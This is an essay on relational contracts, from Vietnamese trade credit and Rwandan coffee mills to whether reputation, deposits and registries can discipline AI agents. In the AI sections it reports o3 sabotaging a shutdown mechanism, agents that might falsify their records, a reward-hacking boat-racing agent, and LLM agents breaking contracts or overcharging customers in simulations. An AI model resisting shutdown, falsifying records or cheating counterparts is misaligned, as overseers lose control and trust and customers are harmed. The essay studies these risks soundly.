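A mill can risk defaulting partly because it can find another buyer. Similarly, how much a supplier trusts a customer should depend on how easily the customer can find another supplier. In *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, McMillan and Woodruff (1999) measured trust by the share of a bill that a manufacturer lets a customer pay after delivery. They surveyed 259 private firms in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City between 1995 and 1997, when the country's private sector was new. Ninety-one percent of the managers said a court could not enforce a contract with a customer.

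Customers nevertheless paid 38 percent of the average bill after delivery. In 47 percent of relationships the customer got no credit, and in 21 percent it could pay the whole bill later. Suppliers gave more credit to customers who would find it hard to buy elsewhere. One manager said he had no trouble with his customers because his product was specialised and they depended on each other. Suppliers also gave more credit to customers they had known longer or had checked beforehand. Some inspected a new customer's shop before the first sale.

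Suppliers also gave more credit to customers they had found through other manufacturers. Other firms might have told the supplier that the customer was reliable, or they might also stop selling to a customer who didn't pay. McMillan and Woodruff distinguish these explanations by looking at older relationships. A recommendation should matter less once the supplier has dealt with the customer for a while, but the threat of a wider boycott should matter just as much. The extra credit lasted, which suggests that suppliers relied on the threat. Family ties had a similar but less certain effect.

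The survey observed each relationship only once, not before and after a shock, so rival explanations are harder to exclude than in the coffee study. A customer that reliably pays its bills will keep its suppliers longer, get more credit and perhaps receive better introductions, even if nobody threatens it. Delayed payment also gives a customer time to inspect the goods, so some of the credit may reflect doubts about the supplier instead of trust in the customer. The sample came from a chamber of commerce, whose members were probably more successful than average. It also included each firm's longest-running relationships, which probably worked better than most.

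Learning about new partners also matters in other trade records. Antràs and Foley, whose work Macchiavello and Morjaria describe, studied an American exporter of frozen and refrigerated food that was more likely to demand payment in advance from new customers and from importers in countries with weak institutions. The threat of lost trade still matters, because a supplier who learns that a customer is patient also learns that the customer values future orders, which makes the threat more credible.

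Switching costs also fit the theory. A customer who would have to search for months to replace a supplier has a worse outside option, so the relationship has a larger surplus. Switching costs are a rival explanation only when a firm stays with a partner without ever being tempted to cheat. The Kenyan growers kept supplying their direct buyers when they could have sold their roses for more at auction that same week, so difficulty finding another outlet cannot explain their choice. They probably stayed partly because other direct buyers were hard to find, which made the ones they had worth keeping.

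### Competition between coffee mills

If a customer with few alternatives is easier to trust, competition should make informal agreements harder to keep. Macchiavello and Morjaria tested this in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (2020), which studies the mills that buy coffee cherries from small farmers. In 2012 they surveyed nearly all of Rwanda's 214 mills and, for each mill, five randomly chosen farmers from the same sector, a local administrative area of about 50 square kilometres. The mills and farmers make promises to each other throughout the year.

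| Time of year | Informal agreement | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before harvest | The mill gives the farmer supplies and loans | The farmer sells the crop to another mill |
| During harvest | The farmer delivers cherries and waits for part of the payment | The mill keeps the money |
| After harvest | The mill lends money for school fees or emergencies | The farmer does not repay |

In a later survey, a third of the farmers who received delayed payments said a mill had at some time failed to make one.

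Macchiavello and Morjaria combined the answers of managers and farmers into an index of how much each mill used such agreements. Mills with more competitors nearby had lower scores, but competition may not be the cause. New mills might open next to badly run ones, or in places where farmers can borrow from a bank and do not need a mill's help.

To get round this, Macchiavello and Morjaria used an engineering plan from the early 2000s. The plan listed the features of a good site for a mill, such as a spring at the right height and a road within a kilometre, but nobody had the maps to apply it at the time. They gathered the data and scored every square kilometre of Rwanda. They then compared mills that had equally suitable land within 5 kilometres but differed in the suitability of the land between 5 and 10 kilometres away. Mills with better sites in that outer ring had more competitors because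 of geography.

Each additional mill within 10 kilometres lowered the index by 0.28 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate from the simple comparison. Agreements before, during and after the harvest all weakened by about the same amount. Mills facing more competition processed less coffee, received it less regularly, had higher unit costs and produced lower-quality coffee.

Farmers did not benefit either. Prices did not rise, farmers sold less coffee to mills in total, and an additional mill reduced their revenue by about 8 percent. The delayed payments explain why farmers lost from competition among buyers, which normally helps sellers.

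Suppose a farmer has 100 kilograms of cherries and needs the same amount of money at harvest and later in the year, but has no good way to save. A trusted mill pays 200 Rwandan francs a kilogram, half at once and half later, so the farmer gets 10,000 francs each time. A farmer who cannot rely on the later payment has to dry some of the cherries at home and sell them after the harvest, for the equivalent of 140 francs a kilogram. This farmer does best by selling 41 kilograms to a mill and drying the other 59, which brings in about 8,200 francs each time. If competition raised the mill price to 250 francs but the farmer still could not rely on later payment, the farmer would get about 9,000 francs each time. The price would have to reach 350 francs to bring that back to 10,000. Real delayed payments are usually only 5 to 10 percent of the total, so the example exaggerates the loss, but many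 farmers say they dry coffee at home to have money later.

Competition weakened the agreements in two ways. Farmers who lived near a rival mill had weaker agreements with their own, perhaps because they were tempted to take their own mill's loans and sell elsewhere. Agreements were also weaker when a farmer's mill faced competitors that the farmer could not reach. Better alternatives for the farmer cannot explain this second result, but those competitors reduced the mill's profits and therefore the future income that made its promises credible.

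The main threat to the comparison is that places suited to mills might also offer farmers better jobs, markets or banks, which would reduce their need for a mill's help. Macchiavello and Morjaria found no sign of this. Leaving roads and coffee trees out of the site scores made little difference to the result, although the effect fell to 0.18 in one version of the test.

The average mill in the study already had six competitors, so the estimate measures the effect of adding one more in a fairly crowded area. The effect seemed weaker where a mill had fewer than four competitors. A farmer with only one mill in reach may well gain from a second. Macchiavello and Morjaria suggest that too many mills may open when nobody can enforce contracts, because a new mill does not bear the losses it causes by disrupting existing agreements.

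### Where competition helps

VoxDev's *The dangers of emerging-market competition* suggests that the warning from Rwanda should apply to other emerging markets that depend on relational contracts. Evidence from elsewhere is less consistent. Macchiavello and Morjaria cite Ghani and Reed's work on ice sellers in Sierra Leone, where the sudden arrival of a new manufacturer seems to have led sellers to offer customers more credit. They also cite Fisman and Raturi's study of five African countries, in which suppliers with monopoly power gave less credit. Both findings seem to conflict with the Vietnamese survey, where customers with few alternatives received more credit.

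This may be partly because sellers can compete by offering credit. When another supplier arrives, customers have less to lose if the old one drops them, so lending to them becomes riskier. But the old supplier also has to offer better terms to keep them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much surplus is left after the newcomer arrives. In Rwanda, each side had to trust the other at different times of the year, so competition could weaken either side's reason to keep the agreement, whereas with ordinary trade credit only the customer can cheat, by not paying.

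A field experiment supports the idea that a buyer's expected profit matters. Casaburi and Reed, also cited by Macchiavello and Morjaria, offered a higher resale price to randomly chosen traders, and those traders lent more to the farmers who supplied them. Because the choice was random, differences in the traders' honesty or experience cannot explain the result. The traders may have lent more because each farmer's crop was worth more to them, or because they were competing harder for it.

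## Whether the conditions hold for AI agents

The rose growers and coffee mills had owners who wanted next year's income, so a buyer could punish them by taking it away. An AI agent usually has a firm behind it that wants income too. When a shop's AI agent sends out the wrong goods and customers leave, the shop loses money, but that loss may or may not change what the agent does.

Models of contracting between people apply easily to the firm, whether staff or software do the work. The firm can retrain, restrict or replace an AI agent that drives customers away. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites an argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to their reputations. The agent's own response to incentives matters when nobody can find the firm, or when the firm cannot control the agent.

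### What an AI agent has to lose

An AI agent draws no wage, so it loses nothing by being dismissed unless it has a goal that depends on staying in operation. Kolt finds a similar problem with legal penalties and informal sanctions. Fines and prison deter those who value money or freedom, and a bad reputation deters those who want the benefits of a good one. Termination may also be impractical, because switching off an AI agent that runs something important can seriously harm its user, and some AI agents may resist. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism.

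A designer could give an AI agent a stake by making it value its own money, but the agent would then have a reason to favour itself over its user. Agency law exists to control that conflict of interest. Kolt takes this point from the philosopher Matthew Oliver, and adds that an agent which valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

The reward must also be something the AI agent pursues. Levin's agreements work because money can move between the parties. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers typically train AI agents to optimise narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. A promised bonus of 30 gives such an agent no incentive, so they ask whether some form of money or record-keeping could provide one. Many AI agents also exist for a single task. If a firm starts a program to book one flight and then deletes it, the program has no future dealings to protect,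 though the firm has later flights to book.

Firms can also change an AI agent's program, which is more direct than imposing sanctions. A designer could in principle write a reward that leaves no reason to shirk, but Hadfield and Koh stress that designers cannot be sure what an AI agent is optimising. Kolt also thinks many failures come from a lack of competence. If a customer-service AI agent misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case, it isn't shirking, and no threat would teach it the policy. Threatening the firm can still help, because the firm decides how much to spend on testing and checking.

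### Terms that nobody wrote down

A threat is of little use if the threatened party cannot tell what would count as a breach. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an incomplete contract to a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour. Designers cannot think of everything when they write a reward function. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system circled the targets collecting points and never finished the race.

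Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later a vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase. She reads into the contract an implied term about breakages, because she expects that if she broke the vase she would have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed. Employers know that law and shared norms supply such terms, so they are more willing to hire people on incomplete contracts.

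A rule against breaking things would not solve the robot's problem. Nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed, but people might care a great deal if the vase were sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what the people around them would condemn. They doubt that outside penalties can work on AI as they do on people, but they think a designer could create a natural counterpart to guilt and shame by programming in a loss for any action that the system predicts the community would judge wrongful.

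Unlike a relational contract, such a loss does not depend on future trade, so it would work at any interest rate and even on the last job, much as conscience did for the fair-minded workers in the laboratory markets. But a trading partner can't see whether an agent has it, and later training might remove it. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code also advised a user with marital troubles to try hiring an assassin.

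### A name that lasts

Outside small communities, people have lasting identities largely because states created those identities. Hadfield and Koh mention the Qin dynasty, which imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BCE to make taxation easier. Firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. AI agents had no comparable system when Hadfield and Koh wrote.

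One remedy is to register every AI agent to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and a user who tells an agent to "make $1 million" may foresee little of what it does. Lawmakers could instead treat AI agents as legal persons, like companies, with assets that a court could seize.

Copying and updating make an AI agent's record harder to rely on than a person's. A firm can run a thousand copies of an agent, or put a cheaper model behind the same name overnight. Customers can then infer little about the next job from the old record, unless that record belongs to the firm that chooses the model.

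Anyone who can get a new name for free can cheat under the old one and start again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet and found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Suppose honest trade is worth 10 a period, cheating brings in 30 and the interest rate is 10 percent. If newcomers got full terms at once, a cheat who changed names would lose nothing. If they earn nothing for their first four periods, starting again costs about 32 in present value, more than the extra 20 gained by cheating.

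Honest newcomers bear the same burden. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large population whose members meet at random, have finite lives, can change names and occasionally make mistakes. The diamond club's two years of probation worked in a similar way. A waiting period alone would be a weaker deterrent with AI agents, because an operator could open a hundred names today and wait out every probation at once. The dues would have to include a separate burden for each name, such as a fee or unpaid work.

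Some AI agents can already trade through public blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can join without giving a legal name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, describe ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025. It has three registries:

- **Identity.** Each AI agent gets a token that serves as its identifier.
- **Reputation.** Clients attach public feedback to that identifier.
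- **Validation.** Others can add evidence about the AI agent, such as cryptographic proofs.

An ERC-8004 token lasts, but the person controlling the AI agent can abandon the agent and create another. The token therefore identifies the program but not whoever profits from it.

### When a good name is worth cashing in

Gatta and colleagues model an AI agent whose controller has this option. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's reputation. The level, F, is how well clients rate it, and the maturity, M, is how much evidence supports the rating. In their numerical version, clients give the agent business each period in proportion to √(F × M). If the agent could handle at most 1,000, it handles 300 with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1, and 900 when both are 0.9.

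Each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee of 6 percent of its business, or it can steal 70 percent, pay 50 to set up a new identity, and start again with business of 10. Suppose δ = 0.9 and reputations change so slowly that the amount of business stays the same. Honest work on business of v is then worth 0.06v/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6v, including this period's fee. Cheating is worth 0.7v − 50 + 5, where 5 is the value of the new identity's future fees.

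| Business per period | Honest work, no deposit | Cheating, no deposit | Honest work, 10% deposit | Cheating, 10% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 95 | 114 | 75 |
| 400 | 240 | 235 | 228 | 195 |
| 600 | 360 | 375 | 342 | 315 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 655 | 570 | 555 |

Without a deposit, the AI agent stays honest while it handles less than about 446 and cheats once it handles more. Customers would be safe with the well-rated newcomer and not with the equally well-rated veteran. A better reputation promises more future fees, but it also puts more money within reach. If θ is the share that can be stolen and f is the fee, the second effect is stronger when

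θ > f/(1 − δ).

Here θ is 0.7 and the right-hand side is 0.6. At δ = 0.95, the right-hand side rises to 1.2, and AI agents stay honest at every level of reputation.

Gatta and colleagues note that δ is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, which should favour fast software. But their model limits a theft to one period's business. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* that a firm can replicate an AI agent to work on many jobs at once, limited mainly by the cost of computing. A controller could therefore take on many jobs and cheat all the clients at the same time. For the same reason, Klein and Leffler's seller was hard to deter if it could suddenly expand its output.

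Raising the cost of a fresh start from 50 to just over 105 would keep even the largest AI agent in the example honest, while cutting it to zero would lead all of them to cheat. The time needed to rebuild a record also matters. Under the maturity formula that Gatta and colleagues use, a new identity needs 23 periods to reach a maturity of 0.5 if each period's activity has a weight of a tenth in the record, and more than 2,200 if the weight is a thousandth.

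An AI agent that cheats may not even need a new name. Suppose clients treat a theft as one very bad review with a weight of a tenth. If both of the agent's numbers were at 0.9, its level would fall to 0.81 and its business would fall from 900 to about 856. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally profitable at more levels of reputation when the agent can carry on with a lowered reputation than when misconduct forces it to start again. A registry that averages thefts with late deliveries would therefore punish theft far too lightly.

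### Deposits

The last two columns of the table add a deposit equal to 10 percent of the AI agent's business, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. Locking up this money costs the agent 3 percent of the deposit each period in lost returns. With the deposit, honest work is more profitable than cheating at every level. In this example, a deposit of about 8 percent of the agent's business would be enough.

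A deposit costs honest AI agents the returns they could have earned on the money. On a deposit of 100, lost returns of 3 a period add up to 30 over time, while a cheat loses the whole 100. If the lost returns were more than 10 a period, the deposit would cost an honest agent more than a cheat. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit can then increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of business. Under their assumptions, the increase is never enough to make an honest agent cheat, at least when reputations change very slowly. They leave open what happens when the deposit costs more than the fee brings in.

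Deposits also reduce the quality of honest work. An AI agent that keeps less of each fee gains less from attracting more business, so it spends less on doing the job well. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend a deposit just large enough to prevent cheating. In their model, AI agents also put in less effort as their ratings rise and more as their records mature. The effect of maturity may not hold in practice, because the model gives a new review the same weight however many came before it. With real clients, a long record may make a new bad review matter less, as it may have for the oldest Kenyan suppliers.

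Software can hold a deposit so that neither side can decide alone to keep it, as an employer could keep a worker's bond, but someone still has to decide who cheated. ERC-8183, an Ethereum proposal from February 2026, gives a similar decision to an evaluator. The client pays in advance, the provider submits the work, and the evaluator either releases the payment to the provider or refunds the client.

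Gatta and colleagues assume that only cheaters lose their deposits. If mistaken rulings cost honest AI agents 2 percent of their deposits each period, honest work on business of 1,000 would be worth 550 instead of 570, and cheating would again be more profitable. These figures use illustrative parameters, not records of real AI agents.

### When reputation pays for checking

A more ordinary temptation than theft is to save money by checking less carefully. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that buy answers from large AI models, check them and sell them on. Customers can't see how carefully a firm checks, but they notice when they get a hallucination, a false answer that the AI model presents as true, and then they leave for good.

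In the paper's numerical example, scaled up by 100, a firm buys answers for 5 each, and 20 percent of them are wrong. Checking costs 12.5 and reduces the error rate to about 10 percent. A firm that skips the check saves 12.5 but is 10 percentage points more likely to lose the customer. At δ = 0.95, the firm will check only if the customer's future business is worth about 131, which requires a profit of 19 a period. The price is therefore about 36, made up of 5 for the answer, 12.5 for checking and 19 in profit. At δ = 0.75 the profit would have to be 54, and if the future counted for nothing, no firm would check.

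Klein and Leffler's price premium also appears in markets for AI answers. Iyidogan and Ozkes find that firms check answers more, and charge more, when a larger share of their customers would suffer badly from an error, as they expect in law and medicine. In their example, firms also switch to a more accurate and more expensive AI model once such customers make up about a quarter of the market.

Reputation works better here than in the model of Gatta and colleagues, largely because the seller is a lasting firm that cannot change its name and can save only the cost of one check by cheating. The result therefore concerns the incentives of the firm, since the software that produces the answers has none in this model.

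Losing a customer may even hurt such a firm more than losing a job hurts a human worker. In the Zurich labour market, a worker who lost one job could fill the time with another. Software can serve every customer as long as the firm can get enough computing power, so a new customer does not make up for a lost one, because the firm could have served both.

Customers have to notice the errors. If they noticed only half, the profit in the example would have to rise from 19 to about 25. Zhang and colleagues expect hidden work to be a serious problem with AI agents, because clients will find it hard to trace actions such as changes to background files. Many AI providers also charge by the token, a small unit of text, so they can earn more by padding an answer without making an error that would drive the customer away.

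### Records and the will to punish

Human traders relied on memory, letters and gossip. Kolt notes that designers can make AI agents automatically keep detailed records of their activities, which could let a buyer check thousands of past jobs before placing an order.

Software may also make records easier to manipulate. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents might erase or falsify their records, or choose not to remember something when ignorance gives them an advantage. They cite work by Pei, who finds that when members of a community can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down if they are long-lived but can sometimes survive if their lives are moderately long. This reverses the usual rule that a longer future makes cooperation easier. An operator with many easily created identities can also use some of them to praise the others, a problem that Gatta and colleagues leave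 out of their model.

Even accurate records can do harm if they are kept forever. A permanent blacklist would exclude an AI agent that broke a contract by accident, and customers may all choose the few agents with long, favourable histories. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether AI agents should be able to sell their records. A buyer who had paid for a good record would have something to lose, but the record would describe the seller's work.

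Customers must also be willing to act on what they learn. Suppose moving to another AI provider would cost a firm 50, while its present provider's careless work costs it 3 a period, which has a present value of 30 at an interest rate of 10 percent. The firm will stay because switching would cost more, and a provider that knows this can be that careless without losing the firm's business. An AI agent instructed to find the lowest price may also buy from a provider known to cheat, unless its instructions include accounting for that risk.

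The Maghribi merchants in Greif's account avoided known cheats because a cheat had to be paid more to stay honest. If an AI provider can show that an update has removed a fault, customers do not have that reason to avoid it. Forgiving the provider is then sensible, but it reduces what the provider loses by releasing a faulty product.

### Reading the other side's program

Unlike people, who cannot inspect each other's intentions, programs can sometimes read each other's code. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that this can support cooperation between programs that meet only once. Suppose two programs each earn 10 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gains 30 and the other loses 30. Each owner submits the same program, which reads the other program, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise cheats. An owner who submits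 anything else faces a cheating opponent and earns nothing at best. Both owners therefore do best to submit the same program, and each earns 10.

The agreement does not depend on future trade, so it would hold even at δ = 0. The agents also do not need identities that last beyond the meeting. If AI agents could rely on this method, they would not need a relational contract for any promise that the code could express.

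The rule is fragile, because a harmless difference between two programs makes both of them cheat. Researchers have responded with programs that predict what the other will do instead of looking for an exact match. Today's AI agents are difficult to predict because they run on neural networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, which even their developers cannot fully interpret, and companies keep the details of their best models secret. Each side also needs proof that the program it inspected is the one running. ERC-8004's validation registry could hold such evidence, including hardware attestations.

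AI agents might also leave fewer gaps in their contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the effort of thinking through and drafting terms among the main reasons contracts are incomplete, and software could greatly reduce that effort. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Haupt and colleagues in which AI systems cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other. Paying a neutral holder in advance, as in ERC-8183, also stops a buyer from withholding a promised bonus at will. None of this helps when an evaluator cannot judge the quality of the work, which is when people rely most on relational contracts.

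Better formal contracts could even weaken the informal promises that remain, as they can in Baker and colleagues' pay model. If two companies' AI agents could draft an acceptable new contract within minutes, the companies could fall back on it after a breach, so each would have less to lose by breaking a promise.

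## Simulations with AI agents

Researchers have begun to put AI agents into artificial markets and record whether the agents keep their promises. The agents run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Before each move, an agent reads a record of play so far and a prompt that describes its role and its goal, which is usually to earn as many points as possible. The points are worth nothing outside the game. Models stronger than any of those tested have since come out.

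### A contract that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called ContractSim, in which one AI agent caters for another. The customer starts with $200 and needs at least one pizza, one pasta dish and one soup in each of five delivery weeks. It makes six payments, one before each delivery and one after the last. The caterer buys the ingredients, and in the harder versions of the game their prices change and some go missing or spoil. The two agents negotiate a contract in plain English, then carry it out over 11 weeks with no court to enforce it and no further messages between them.

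The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol. Every pairing negotiated three times in each of six versions of the game, and 159 of the 162 negotiations led to a contract. About 15 percent of the contracts did not benefit both sides. The agents did not add clauses for foreseeable problems, such as a short delivery, unless the prompt suggested it. This counts against the idea that AI agents will leave fewer gaps in contracts because drafting takes them so little effort.

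Sajja and colleagues tested whether AI agents keep contracts. They wrote 180 contracts themselves and ran 4,860 games, and in every game the agent's partner was one of three simple programs.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| Rational complier | Earns what it can while keeping the contract, even if the other side cheats |
| Rational exploiter | Pays nothing, or delivers nothing, from the start |
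| Rational conditional complier | Keeps the contract until the other side breaks it, then stops paying or delivering |

The conditional complier is also the benchmark. When the AI agents played against it, they broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role.

| | Average final value as customer | Average profit as caterer | Games in which the caterer broke the contract first |
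|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 347 | 54 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 356 | 41 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 366 | 55 | 29% |
| Conditional complier | 344 | 49 | 3% |

The customer's figure is its remaining money plus the value of its meals. The conditional complier also sometimes breaks a contract, because bad luck with supplies can make delivery impossible.

The 90 percent comes from GPT-5.6-Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the final payment once all the meals had arrived. It kept the contract in 83 percent of its turns, which is about the rate expected from missing one payment in six. In one game, Claude Opus 5 as caterer delivered until the remaining payments would no longer cover its ingredients, then stopped. Many of the human workers in Bonn also put in less effort in the last period. A player who cares only about points should cheat at the end against a partner that keeps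 delivering until it sees a breach.

The AI agents broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classified 94 percent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56 percent of the caterers'. When a partner never paid or never delivered, the agents nearly always punished it by ending cooperation, although Claude Opus 5 as caterer lost about 20 points before it did so.

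Sajja and colleagues argue that it can be rational to keep a contract even in a single deal, because nobody would sign with an agent that was visibly planning to cheat. They acknowledge that this argument fails for small breaches. A caterer who expects to lose only the last payment may still sign if the contract is better than none.

ContractSim tests whether AI agents keep a promise when they have no future dealings to protect, whereas relational contracts depend on future dealings. Judging by its averages, a little future trade would probably have been enough to make keeping the contract worthwhile. GPT-5.6-Sol gained about 22 points as a customer by cheating. A customer that keeps its contract ends up with 344 points, compared with 200 without a deal, so each further contract is worth about 144. By the basic condition, future contracts would be worth more than the gain from cheating even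 at an interest rate of 600 percent from one contract to the next. The temptation to cheat could be much greater than this average in a contract with an unusually large final payment.

### Telling an AI agent there will be a next time

Sajja and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt. They told the AI agent not to break the contract first, and to plan ahead so that it would not have to. They also told it that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke this one. With these instructions, the AI agents broke the contract first in only 2.8 to 13.1 percent of games.

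But there was no next contract, so the AI agents were responding to the description of an informal sanction that nobody was going to impose. They might have been reasoning sensibly about the future, since any agent that believed the prompt and cared about later contracts would behave the same way. They might also have taken the description as a hint that the researchers wanted them to be honest. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the stakes described in the prompt. If the next contract is worth too little to outweigh the gain from cheating, an agent that weighs the two should go back to cheating, while one that is following a hint should stay honest.

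Honesty also lowered the agents' scores. With both additions, the customers' results fell towards the conditional complier's, and the caterers' profits fell well below that level, perhaps because they bought spare ingredients to rule out any shortfall. A profit-seeking owner would therefore leave these sentences out of the prompt for a one-off deal. Sajja and colleagues conclude that AI agents will need real institutional incentives to keep their contracts.

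### Playing again, with partners and with strangers

In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues gave AI agents a real chance of further rounds. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash in four games where everyone gains if all cooperate but someone can gain more by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The other games were a trust game, a price-cutting game and a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

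The table puts average earnings on a scale where 0 percent means that everyone cheats and 100 percent means that everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average result |
|---|---|
| One round only | 7% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| A new partner each round, whose recent record is visible | 32% |
| The same, with the records of the partner's past partners as well | 23% |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who asks it to | 70% |
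| Binding payments that depend on what each player does | 80% |

In the repeated games, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, at that probability, self-interested players could cooperate fully under each set of added rules. Because the incentives were strong enough in every case, the differences between the rows come from how the models played. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned most. With the same partner each time, the result rose from 59 to 99 percent, which suggests that the less cooperative models did worse once their partners could respond.

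Reputation worked badly because the AI agents did little to reward a good record. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. They did punish bad records, and cheated 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had just cheated. But an agent that punishes a cheat then looks like a cheat to its next partner, which is the problem Kandori's labels solve. Longer records could have shown which agents were only punishing, but results were slightly worse with them.

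Tewolde and colleagues also found that reputation worked better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They tested this only in the prisoner's dilemma, with a 70, 80 or 90 percent chance of another round, and did not explain the result. Game length may be part of the reason, since a game lasts about three rounds on average at 70 percent and ten at 90 percent. If AI agents start out cooperative and stop cooperating after they meet a cheat, shorter games will look more cooperative.

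When partners stayed the same, changing the probability of another round made little difference. This is consistent with the theory. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats gains 1 and then loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation is self-enforcing whenever that probability is at least 50 percent, and all three settings were above that. To find out whether AI agents respond to the value of future trade, researchers would have to test probabilities below 50 percent and see whether cooperation stops.

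### Customers who keep going back to cheats

The experiment in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) is the closest to the human labour markets, because customers could choose whom to deal with and remember how a seller had treated them. As in car repair, the sellers knew what the customers needed and the customers did not. Four sellers and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds.

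Each round, a customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. A thorough treatment fixes either and costs the seller 6, while a cheap treatment fixes only a small problem and costs 2. A customer whose problem is fixed gains 10 minus the price, and a customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and in the basic version they can give the cheap one and charge for the thorough one. A customer whose problem remains can work out that the seller gave the cheap treatment, but a customer with a small problem cannot tell whether it paid too much.

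In half the markets, sellers kept the same label throughout, so customers could avoid one that had cheated them. In the other half, the labels changed every round. Customers knew only their own history and could not warn each other. Erlei and Meub also varied the sellers' goal, and whether customers could verify which treatment they had received. They ran 15 markets for each combination, 240 in all. They compared the results with those of an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which people played almost the same game.

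The table covers markets without verification. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem.

| Sellers | Undertreatment, changing labels | Undertreatment, fixed labels | Overcharging, changing labels | Overcharging, fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
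| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise both sides' total payoff | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

People undertreated and overcharged less when customers could recognise them. GPT-5.1 did not show this pattern. With no stated goal, sellers with fixed labels undertreated less but overcharged more. The four customers together earned 184 over the 16 rounds with fixed labels and 103 with changing ones. The effect on income reversed when sellers maximised their own payoff, with customers earning 55 with fixed labels and 160 with changing ones. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market.

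Customers chose mostly by price. If a seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the thorough one, the customer's problem goes away half the time, so the customer gains 5 on average before paying. Staying out of the market earns 1.6, so the customer should pay at most 3.4. With fixed labels and selfish sellers, customers paid 4.1 on average and kept coming back. Most also went to the cheapest seller. A seller with any customers served about three of the four on average, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment. In single-round markets, selfish sellers had set prices so high that customers stayed away. Over 16 rounds they learned to lower their prices but did not become honest.

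The firms in the Zurich labour market rehired good workers, which gave workers a reason to make an effort. The AI customers gave sellers no similar reason to be honest. Switching between sellers is a weak punishment when all four cheat, and the effective punishment would have been to stay out of the market.

The sellers' behaviour is less surprising. Everyone knew that the market would close after round 16, and Erlei and Meub point out that reputation should then make no difference to purely selfish players. Human sellers still did better than that prediction. The experiment is also narrower than it looks, because all eight participants ran on GPT-5.1, so a single tendency of the model, such as attending to price, affects every customer at once.

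### The goal in the prompt

In the table, fixed labels, which meant a seller could lose a customer, changed undertreatment by at most 13 percentage points. Changing the one sentence that set the seller's goal, from its own payoff to fairness or the total payoff, cut undertreatment from 100 percent to 6 percent or less.

The AI agents in ContractSim and CoopEval also had instructions to maximise their own results. Under those instructions, the models in ContractSim broke contracts 16 to 90 percent of the time. The rate might be much lower if a company gave its AI agent a different goal.

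A company might not want to use sellers that maximise the total payoff, because they attracted nearly all the customers but charged so little that they usually lost money. Sellers told to care about fairness did better. When customers could verify which treatment they had received, these sellers earned more than those told to maximise their own payoff (1.15 a round against 0.85 with fixed labels), so a profit-seeking owner would have a reason to choose the fairer goal. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it comes from one model and depends on customers having a way to check their treatment, which is often missing where people rely on relational contracts.

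### Penalties that need a reminder

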